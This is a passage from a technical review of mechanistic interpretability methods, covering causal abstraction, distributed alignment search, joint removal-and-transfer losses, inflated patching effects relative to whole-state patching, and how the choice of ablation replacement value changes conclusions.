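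The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has separate tracks for circuits and causal variables. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, such benchmarks rank methods by how strongly a patch produces the predicted output or by how often it does so, which is IIA. Both RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also report whole-state patching as a baseline. A high rank on IIA is therefore evidence that a method finds subspaces that control the output, but the rank would be the same whether or not the network had a spare copy. IIA also depends only on which answer scores highest. If whole-state patching already produces the predicted answer, a direction with a much larger effect gets no higher IIA, so IIA doesn't show the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measure with logits.

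### One language for several tests

Geiger and colleagues argue that activation patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and concept erasure are all special cases of causal abstraction. (Concept erasure removes the information about a concept from an activation.) Patching fits directly, because it is an interchange intervention. For the other methods they use a high-level model with only three variables: an input X, an output Y, and a switch Z that is 1 when the researcher has carried out the ablation. When Z is 0, Y is the intact network's output. The methods differ in what Y should be when Z is 1:

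- In concept erasure, Y is the degraded behaviour expected of a network without the concept.
- In circuit analysis, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and Y is the behaviour the circuit should preserve.
- Causal scrubbing uses the same model as circuit analysis. The researcher's hypothesis only determines which inputs the algorithm may swap, and the algorithm never intervenes on the hypothesis itself.

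Although the tests share a language, passing one does not imply passing another. The model for erasure records only whether someone has erased the subject's number, and has no variable for the number itself. Geiger and colleagues say that such a test can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. The usual model for IIA has a variable for number but cannot represent the number as missing.

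A joint criterion would need both conditions in one causal model. One way to do this is to give N a third value, "absent", alongside "singular" and "plural". The researcher would then have to settle several things that ordinary IIA leaves out.

The alignment must map a zero coordinate to "absent". The standard construction does not do this, because it maps only values that the network produces on some input. The high-level model must also specify an output for "absent". Neither verb would be right, so the model could output the probability of a plural verb, which should be 0.5 when the value is "absent". Comparing this probability with the network's requires a measure of distance instead of a count of correct verbs.

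Finally, the researcher must decide how to combine the results, because Geiger and colleagues' definition of an approximate abstraction leaves open the distance, the distribution over interventions and the summary statistic. An average would let good transfers make up for failed removals. For example, if nine in ten interventions were transfers, unit a in the network that computes 2a + b would pass at least 90% of the interventions. In 2019, Beckers and colleagues proposed a stricter version that uses the largest distance over all interventions, so a subspace passes only if it does well on both transfers and removals.

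Even this criterion would test sufficiency only with the rest of the activation in its normal state. Schiffman's test keeps the subspace and replaces everything else with an average, so it would need another switch for the complement.

### Any algorithm, any network

The results so far assume that Q is a rotation, so a variable occupies a flat subspace. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map φ in place of Q, including a neural network. A researcher applies φ to the activation, replaces some of the resulting coordinates and applies the inverse of φ.

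Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on φ, an alignment with perfect IIA exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
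- The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

φ can act as a lookup table, so the network itself doesn't have to calculate the variable. Each input produces a distinct activation, from which φ can recover everything about the input, including the variable's value. Every output can be produced by some activation, so the inverse of φ can map each patched combination to an activation that produces the predicted answer.

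The experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps, even for networks that fail the last condition. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that makes both comparisons dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. The non-linear map also reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights. For an algorithm that first copies the whole first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small.

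They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm's single variable was the order of the names. Non-linear maps achieved perfect IIA on untrained models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

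But these maps had low IIA on test prompts whose names did not appear in the training prompts. They had generalised to new combinations of familiar names, but not to name order in general. Testing on unfamiliar names is therefore a practical safeguard, because the theorem shows that a perfect map exists but not that anyone can learn one that works on new data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to causal-abstraction analysis. They found no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

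One reply is to make the restriction part of the definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps, so the claim that any network implements any algorithm is incomplete until someone names the class. They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality that compares the first pair of objects and separately computes the final answer from all four. The circuit has no variable for the second comparison, but the final answer shows whether the two comparisons agree, so a map can reconstruct the second comparison from the first and the final answer. With that map, the circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results. However, to change the first comparison, a researcher must fix one variable and also rewrite the mechanism of another, which makes it less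 natural to say that the circuit implements this algorithm.

Researchers disagree about which class of maps is suitable. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, a search limited to rotations will miss real variables, but allowing any map will also turn up variables that the network doesn't represent.

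### False variables with linear maps

Restricting the search to linear maps only partly removes the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. They also consider a false algorithm in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

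A direction halfway between the new neuron and the model's real number direction can make this algorithm look right. Suppose the neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number coordinate is −1 for both because both subjects are singular. Patching from "woman" into "man" along the halfway direction adds 2 to each coordinate. The number coordinate becomes 1, so the model outputs "are". Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions work in a similar way, but here the model uses the output-changing direction all the time, and the two combined directions represent different concepts.

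In this example, a test can expose the error only if it includes pairs with the same gender. Patching from "man" into "woman" gives "is", as the false algorithm predicts, so the direction scores 100% on pairs with different genders. But patching from one sentence about a woman into another changes neither coordinate, so the model still outputs "is", while the false algorithm predicts "are".

Sutter and colleagues report that DAS finds such features in pretrained models on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature.

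## How can removal and transfer be trained in one loss?

Researchers can train a subspace for both removal and transfer by including a term for each in the loss, usually with a third term to preserve the model's other behaviour. The resulting subspace depends on how they combine the terms and on what the transfer term rewards. If the transfer term keeps improving as the patch's effect grows, training tends to find a direction that changes the output more than copying the whole activation would.

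### The general form

Published losses differ in detail, but most fit a general form:

L(P) = λ_t L_transfer(P) + λ_r L_removal(P) + λ_k L_retain(P)

P is the subspace, and each λ sets how much its term counts. For a direction p that is supposed to hold the subject's number, the terms could be:

- L_transfer = −log Pr(source's verb), after patching p from a source sentence whose subject has the other number.
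- L_removal = −½[log Pr("is") + log Pr("are")], after setting the coordinate along p to zero. This is lowest when the two verbs are equally likely, as in DiscoGP's completeness loss.
- L_retain = the KL divergence between the intact and the altered model's predictions on text where the subject's number doesn't matter.

Each term rules out directions that might satisfy the others. In the network that computes 2a + b, the removal term rules out a, which transfers perfectly but has a second copy in b. In the min(a, b) network, the transfer term rules out a because it is necessary but not sufficient. The retention term rules out a direction that the model needs for all text, because removing it would ruin everything else along with the choice of verb. The retention term is useless by itself, since a direction with no effect at all would satisfy it.

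Removal and transfer can also give different results in real models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a direction in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that distinguishes causes from effects. Erasing it in a test on 30 pairs of prompts affected the model's internal comparison of the two, but pushing activations along it did not detectably flip the model's yes-or-no answer. The paper treats the second result as inconclusive because a larger sample or a stronger push might show an effect.

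### When one term pays for another

A weighted sum lets a very good score on one requirement make up for a bad score on another. Suppose two directions have the same retention loss and produce the results below. The table shows the removal loss minus 0.69, its lowest possible value, so that the removal and transfer losses both have a minimum of zero.

| | Lopsided direction | Balanced direction |
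|---|---|---|
| Probability of the source's verb after patching | 99% | 67% |
| Probability of the original verb after removal | 90% | 75% |
| Transfer loss | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Removal loss above its minimum | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Sum of the two | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Larger of the two | 0.51 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, the lopsided direction has the lower total loss, even though removing it barely affects the model. Doubling the weight on removal reverses the choice, since the lopsided direction's total is then 1.03 and the other's is 0.69. The choice of weights therefore determines which failures are acceptable.

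Training can instead minimise the larger of the two losses, which favours the balanced direction because each step works on whichever requirement is further from being met. This makes sense only if the losses are on comparable scales, which is why the table subtracts the minimum. For scores, where higher is better, the equivalent is to take the lower score, and a harmonic mean is a softer version.

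Another option is to use removal as a constraint. The researcher could require that neither verb has a probability above 80% after removal, and then look for the direction that transfers best among those that meet this limit. This rules out the lopsided direction, however well it transfers. But the researcher has to choose the limit, and there may be no direction that meets it.

A cross-entropy transfer term can't fall below zero, so raising the target's probability from 67% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.39. If the loss instead subtracts the logit difference, it has no lower limit, and a strong enough transfer effect can outweigh any given failure of removal.

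### Two published losses

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, use all three terms to find directions for whether a simple statement is true. The model reads a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and answers yes or no. For a direction v, the terms are:

- Addition: −log Pr(yes), after adding v to the activations for a false statement.
- Ablation: −log(1 − Pr(yes)), after removing the component along v for a true statement.
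- Retention: the KL divergence over 30 tokens of the model's responses to general instructions.

The addition term inserts the same vector into every prompt instead of copying a value from a source run. The ablation term is lowest when the model confidently answers "no". If removing a direction left the model undecided, the ablation loss would still be 0.69, so this loss rewards reversing the answer and not just removing the information behind it.

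Removing a single direction switched 98.6% to 100% of correct answers in five Qwen and Gemma models. However, Yu and colleagues label these directions as differences in means (the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones), so a direction found without the joint loss may have done just as well. They also trained cones, which are sets of up to five perpendicular directions in which any positive mixture should have the same effect. Five-dimensional cones switched at least 97% of answers in the three larger models, but only 65.3% and 27.1% in the two smaller ones. This rate counts only answers that become wrong after removal, so it doesn't measure how well the directions transfer.

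The average KL divergence on unrelated instructions was low, between 0.026 and 0.045, partly because the researchers discarded any cone that contained a direction with a divergence above 0.1. This cut-off is a constraint applied on top of a weighted sum. The same method failed to find a meaningful cone for sentiment in film reviews.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train one vector both to add a concept to a model's responses and to suppress it. The concepts are everyday ones such as "terms related to apple trees". For each instruction, the method, called RePS, uses an ordinary response y and a response yᶜ that includes the concept. Its loss is

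L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Δ⁺ measures how much the model prefers yᶜ to y after the vector w has been added. Δ⁻ measures how much it prefers y to yᶜ after the following intervention:

h_nulled = h − (max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

This is ordinary ablation if the activation has a positive component along w, and it changes nothing otherwise. Both preferences use the average log-probability per token, with extra weight on the favoured response if the intact model assigns it a low probability. The loss has no separate retention term, although its second half partly serves that purpose by favouring the ordinary response. The training instructions don't call for the concept, so the intact model probably favours the ordinary response already, and the removal half is therefore partly satisfied from the start.

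Wu and colleagues compare RePS with training the same kind of vector just to predict the response text. The table shows a language model's grades of the outputs, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Adding: text prediction | Adding: RePS | Suppressing: text prediction | Suppressing: RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 10 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
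| Gemma-3 12B | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

RePS adds concepts better in all four cases but suppresses them better only in the two larger models. The suppression test subtracts a multiple of the vector, whereas training sets the component along the vector to zero, so the scores don't show whether the kind of removal used in training works. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) later used only the half of the loss that adds a concept, since suppression was not its aim.

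A direction can also pass both tests without being trained on them jointly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fits a direction for a type of response it calls derailing and tests it afterwards. Adding the direction produced the behaviour. Removing it at all 80 layers reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the data and from 23 to 5 on the other, while removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses. A joint loss is worth its extra complexity only if it does better than simpler methods like this.

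### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz show why choosing the direction with the largest transfer effect can be a mistake. They compare each learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at a site and involves no training. They measure each effect as the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. G is the effect of whole-state patching at a site.

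For one pair of prompts, let Δ = h_source − h_base. Let w be the gradient, a vector that describes how quickly the log odds change as the activation moves in each direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate it halfway between the base and source activations. Patching along a direction d of length one adds (d·Δ)d to the base activation. To first order, which means treating the later layers as linear over this change, the effect is

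e(d) = (d·w)(d·Δ)

The first factor is how strongly later layers respond to d, and the second is how much d differs between the runs. Over many pairs, the average effect is

e(d) = dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries. This is also the first-order effect of whole-state patching. The same holds for a subspace P of any size, whose effect is the trace of PᵀMP. It follows that

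e(part) + e(complement) = G

A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when its complement moves the output in the opposite direction, whether or not the part isolates the variable more cleanly.

The largest effect any single direction can have is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of M, which depends on the network and the prompts. For one pair, λ₁ = ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), which is greater than the whole-state effect w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. The loss determines how close the learned direction's effect comes to λ₁, and a loss that always falls as the average effect grows will select the direction that reaches it.

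### A two-dimensional example

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Only the first coordinate differs between the runs, but later layers respond equally to both coordinates. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1. M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w.

| Direction patched | Change to the base activation | Effect | Change left in the complement | Effect of the complement |
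|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along Δ | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Along w | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| Halfway between | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Patching along the halfway direction moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although that coordinate is the same in both runs. Patching the complement moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two changes cancel when a researcher copies the whole activation.

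Tanyel and Ayvaz don't use the example to test a joint criterion, but we can calculate the result from their theorem. Suppose a direction must transfer the behaviour and its complement must have no effect. The second condition is a form of removal, because patching the complement into the base run is the same as replacing the source run's coordinate along the direction with the base's. If the complement has no effect, this replacement returns the log odds to their value in the base run. The halfway direction fails because replacing its coordinate takes the log odds 0.207 past that value. In this plane, only the directions of Δ and w pass.

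The two passing directions are 45° apart. The input changes the activation along one, and the output is most sensitive to changes along the other. The joint condition rules out the inflated effect but doesn't distinguish between the two directions.

The calculation also shows that, to first order, the two halves of the joint criterion are the same condition once the transfer target is G. Since the effects add up to G, the complement's effect is zero exactly when the direction's effect is G. Suppose a loss penalises the square of each error:

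(e(d) − G)² + (e(complement))² = 2(e(d) − G)²

Adding the second term only doubles the first, so there is no trade-off between them, and changing their weights doesn't change which direction has the lowest loss. Cross-entropy, however, keeps falling as the effect grows beyond G, so adding a complement term to it would create a conflict.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search (DAS) as separating the high-level variables from an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The halfway direction shows that training on transfer doesn't guarantee this separation, since that direction's complement does affect the output.

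### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks that included grammatical agreement, sentiment, factual attributes and indirect object identification. They started at the readout, which is the last layer's output at the last token position. Only a final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow, so copying the whole activation there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this total effect T.

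They trained one direction for each task and model, using the same random starting directions for each loss. In 1,124 cases, some direction had an effect reliably larger than T. DAS with cross-entropy found such a direction in 1,096 of these cases. Its median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across the models. When they instead penalised the squared difference between each pair's effect and its total effect, the resulting effect was typically within 3% of T.

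When all the pairs contrast the same two answers, the gradients share almost the same direction, and the maximum effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation. This angle is 45° in the two-dimensional example. Its median in the real models was 79.7°, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect. Predictions made from the angle before any training had a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% in the 13 models that don't cap their final logits.

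In subject–verb agreement, some of the benchmark's pairs change both the subject's number and the noun, such as "senators" and "minister". Whole-state patching would look too weak if the change of noun pushed the output the other way. To test this alternative explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that change only the number. The learned direction still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of task and model, with medians from 1.20T to 2.14T.

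Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either, unless the new examples are quite different. The excess persisted in 223 of 224 cases with new prompts about factual attributes. On new sentence constructions or templates, the median effect of the directions fell to 0.45T and 0.83T in the two sets of tests. In many of these cases, no direction could reliably exceed T anymore.

Patching the whole state can have a larger effect than patching the best single direction. For indirect object identification with twenty possible names, no single direction reached T, because different pairs of names require the output to move in different directions. But subspaces of 16 dimensions had effects of 1.13T to 1.60T.

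### Matching a distribution

Bao and co-authors (2026) proposed another way to stop a loss from rewarding ever larger effects. Their method, CDAS, uses the same patch as DAS but trains the model's full next-token distribution to match its distribution in the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz included it in their comparison. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the patched distribution, q is the source's and m = ½(p + q), then

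JS(p, q) = ½KL(p ‖ m) + ½KL(q ‖ m)

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 70% in the source run. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the patched probability rises from 70% to 99%. The divergence is zero if the distributions match, and it increases if the patch makes "are" more or less likely than in the source run.

At the readout, the median effect of CDAS was between 0.91T and 1.06T across the models. Individual cases ranged from −0.15T to 1.95T, because the CDAS loss compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just the two answers. Minimizing the squared error can also give an effect other than T, as Tanyel and Ayvaz show with two constructed pairs for which the best single direction under this loss has an average effect of only 0.71T, although another direction reaches exactly T.

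Neither loss includes a removal term. But at the readout, if a direction's effect equals T, its complement has no effect to first order. Giving the transfer term a suitable target therefore imposes most of the joint condition at the readout.

Training to match the target with the squared error can lower accuracy somewhat. Median interchange intervention accuracy at the readout ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 with cross-entropy, 0.86 to 0.94 with the squared error and 0.93 to 0.97 with whole-state patching. A benchmark that ranks methods by accuracy would therefore favour cross-entropy, even though its effects are the most inflated.

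### The right target inside the network

A researcher can't use T as the target at earlier sites, because one token position in one layer usually carries only part of the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured learned and whole-state effects at 18,221 such sites in six small models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them.

Training with squared error and target T also produced effects that were too strong inside the network, exceeding the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09T. When the target was G, the whole-state effect at the same place, the learned effects were close to G. CDAS has a similar weakness because its target is the source run's distribution, which copying a single activation often can't reproduce. Both CDAS and squared error with target T changed the output at thousands of places where whole-state patching had no significant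 positive effect.

Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. Patching a learned direction can make a later attention head attend more to the patched position, even when copying the whole activation would not. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while fixing the attention weights at their values in the base run. This removed 58% of the total excess, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect.

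They recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect e:

1. Measure G*, the effect of whole-state patching at the same place in its best context.
2. Report the ratio e/G*. If it is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If e is above zero but G* is not, don't treat e as evidence that the network uses the site.

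"Best context" means patching the place either alone or together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, whichever gives it the larger effect. This matters if the network's output requires two signals at once, as in the min(a, b) network. The researchers also advise repeating the measurement with the attention weights fixed. The check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts.

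The table shows the results of applying it to Qwen2.5-0.5B on two sentence templates about positive and negative feelings. The first is a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished", and the second ends in "very". Effects are in units of T.

| Place patched | Learned effect | G* | Ratio | Learned effect, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
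| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 0.43 |

At "cherished", the learned direction appears to carry most of the sentiment, but copying the whole activation there has only about an eighth of the direction's effect. At "sweet", the two effects match.

A ratio of one doesn't prove that the network uses that direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching the misleading mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Patching the mixture's complement has no effect: from input 5 into input 1, it gives the hidden state (3, −2, 5) and leaves the output at 1. The mixture therefore passes both halves of the joint condition.

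### What a separate removal term adds

The transfer and complement conditions are the same only to first order. Redundancy appears in the higher-order terms, which describe how the effect of one part depends on another. For example, one small network computes a + b − ab and another computes ab. When a and b are each 0 or 1, these equal max(a, b) and min(a, b). The base activation is (0, 0) and the source activation is (1, 1).

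| | a + b − ab | ab |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of copying both | 1 | 1 |
| First-order effect of a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First-order effect of b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual effect of a | 1 | 0 |
| Actual effect of b | 1 | 0 |

The matrix M is the same for both networks, although either unit is enough in one and both are necessary in the other. In the redundant network, a passes the transfer condition, but its complement, b, also has an effect of 1, so a fails under a joint loss. In the other network, a passes the complement condition but fails the transfer condition. The diagonal direction, which contains both units, passes both conditions in both networks.

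Tanyel and Ayvaz's expansion of the patching effect gives the size of this difference. If a patch adds v to the base activation, its effect up to second order is

w·v + ½vᵀH(v − Δ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term, which we can call c, has the same value for the part and for its complement, so

e(part) + e(complement) = G + 2c

The interaction c is 0.5 in the redundant network and −0.5 in the one that needs both units. A positive value means the part and its complement can partly replace each other, and a negative value means each depends on the other.

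Averaging can hide this interaction. Many datasets use each prompt in a pair once as the base and once as the source. In the redundant network, patching a from plural into singular has an effect of 1, but patching it from singular into plural has no effect, because b is still plural. The average is 0.5, as the first-order formula predicts. The network that needs both units gives the same average, from effects of 0 and 1. A loss that uses only the average effect can't distinguish the two networks, even if it has a separate term for the complement. The loss has to penalise errors for each pair, in each direction, before averaging them.

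## How far does the verdict depend on what replaces the removed activation?

The replacement value can change the verdict on whether a subspace is necessary, even when the network, the prompts and the subspace stay the same. An ablation always replaces the old value with a new one, and later layers respond to the new value. If the behaviour fails, the network may have needed the removed information, or the new value may have disrupted the network in some other way.

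### Five replacement values

Researchers mainly choose from five replacements.

| Replacement | What it destroys | What it leaves | Could the result occur naturally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything in the part, including its average value | Nothing | Only if zero is within the part's usual range |
| Mean over the task's prompts | Whatever varies between prompts | The average value | Often not, since no prompt may produce the average |
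| Value from a random prompt | The link to the current prompt | Information about the random prompt | The value can, but it may conflict with the rest of the activation |
| Value from a counterfactual prompt | The feature the researcher changed | Everything the two prompts share | More often, because the rest of the prompt still matches |
| Optimal constant | Whatever varies between prompts | The constant that best preserves the behaviour | Not necessarily |

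*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation "total" if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current prompt. Replacing an activation with zero, the mean, a value from a random prompt or an optimal constant is therefore total ablation. Counterfactual ablation isn't total, because the researcher makes the counterfactual prompt by editing the current one. In indirect object identification, for example, the edit changes only the names, so the replacement activation still carries information about the rest of the sentence.

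A mean can also leak information. Prompts in this task vary in length, so the mean at the last position of the longest prompt is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions. The mean also depends on the mix of prompts. If a number coordinate is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and 90% of the prompts are plural, the mean is 0.8, so mean ablation would make every subject look plural.

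### Zero or the mean?

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, n and c. Half the prompts have plural subjects, for which n is 1, and the other half have singular subjects, for which n is −1. The coordinate c is either 9 or 11, regardless of the subject. Later layers compute 2n + c − 10, which is the log odds of a plural verb.

| Coordinate replaced | New value | Log odds, plural prompts | Log odds, singular prompts | Right verb | Average loss |
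|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 or 3 | −3 or −1 | 100% | 0.18 |
| c | Zero | −8 | −12 | 50% | 4.00 |
| c | Mean (10) | 2 | −2 | 100% | 0.13 |
| c | From a random prompt | 1 or 3 | −3 or −1 | 100% | 0.18 |
| n | Zero, which is also the mean | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | 50% | 0.81 |
| n | From a random prompt | −3, −1, 1 or 3 | −3, −1, 1 or 3 | 50% | 1.18 |

Coordinate c looks necessary under zero ablation, which makes every verb singular, but unnecessary under mean ablation, which changes no verb. It carries no information about the subject. Because c is always close to 10, later layers subtract 10 from it, so setting c to zero leaves them with −10 instead of a value near 0.

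One argument for zero ablation is that only it removes a component fully, leaving the residual stream as if the component had written nothing. Mean ablation leaves the component's average output in place. In the example, this makes c look dispensable even though the network fails without a value near 10.

Zero ablation can break a network for reasons unrelated to the task. The meaning of zero also depends on how the activation is represented. An engineer could subtract 10 from c and delete the "− 10" from the later layers without changing any output. Zero would then be the mean of the new coordinate and zero ablation would be harmless, so the verdict depends on where in the network the constant is subtracted.

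Zero ablation tests whether the network needs a part's output at all, while mean ablation tests whether it needs that output to vary with the prompt. The claim that a subspace encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural is about information that varies with the prompt, so zero ablation alone is weak evidence for it.

Zero is a better replacement in networks trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero. Li and Janson point out that later layers in such a network learn to treat zero as missing information. But dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each one less necessary.

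The choice of replacement value affects which parts researchers find. Mondorf and colleagues ran their pruning method with zeros and with means and found notably different neurons, even where the circuit found with zeros was highly faithful. Overall, circuits found with zeros were less faithful than those found with means.

### The least damaging constant

Replacing n with zero or with a random prompt's value destroys all information about the current subject's number, but the random value produces a higher loss. Li and Janson explain such differences by separating deletion, the loss of information about the current prompt, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing makes the network treat the prompt as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

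Different replacements can produce extremely different losses. If a classifier must choose between two inputs and loses the only information that distinguishes them, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If it receives the other input's activation instead, it may give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, which makes the loss infinite.

Optimal ablation tries to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces a component's value with the constant

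a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact model's output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between the two. Let a* be the constant that minimizes the expected loss. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than setting the component to a*, because a random replacement's loss is the average over the constants it might produce, and that average can't be lower than the smallest loss among them. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the later layers are linear and the loss is squared error, the mean is already optimal.

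They ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The third column shows the loss under optimal ablation relative to the loss under each other method, for the median component.

| Replacement | Average increase in loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
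| Random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, a better replacement could therefore avoid most of the damage from zero, mean or random replacement without giving the model any information about the prompt. Zero ablation's ranking of the components is also the least similar to counterfactual ablation's. Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same result for the median component, but their averages differ by a factor of eight, so their results must differ greatly for some components.

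The optimal constant isn't neutral, though, because it is the value that lets the rest of the network perform best without the component. In the earlier min(a, b) network, the optimal constant for a is 1, because min(1, b) = b. The network then always answers correctly, so a looks unnecessary, even though setting it to zero destroys the behaviour.

### Replacement values in tests of sufficiency

Tests of sufficiency also need a replacement value for everything outside the part being tested. Li and Janson searched for indirect object identification circuits using four kinds of replacement. The best 1,000-edge circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than with values from random prompts.

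Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand and automatically found ones. The best automatically found circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, while under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer edges had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since the manual circuit came from a careful study of the mechanism. But the manual circuit may be incomplete, in which case a well-chosen constant could be compensating for a missing part.

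Denoising results depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. In an experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson compared two ways of hiding a prompt's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing them with an optimal constant (optimal ablation) reduced it to 8.7%. They then restored the outputs of five consecutive attention layers at the last token. Under optimal ablation, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while under noise no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. Some of that gap may arise because they trained the constant to maximize recovery for the layers they were restoring.

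### Harmless and harmful departures

A common objection to ablation and patching is that they create activations the network never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues call this divergence in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce an unnatural one unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes. If they fill a circle of radius 1, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found divergence in all three of the common methods they tested, including a variant of DAS.

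Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation the claim is about. The simplest case is a change that the next layer's weights map to zero. A patch can also give a coordinate an unusual magnitude without affecting the output if later layers use only the coordinate's sign. A change that is harmless for one claim could still undermine a more detailed one, such as a claim about what an individual weight does.

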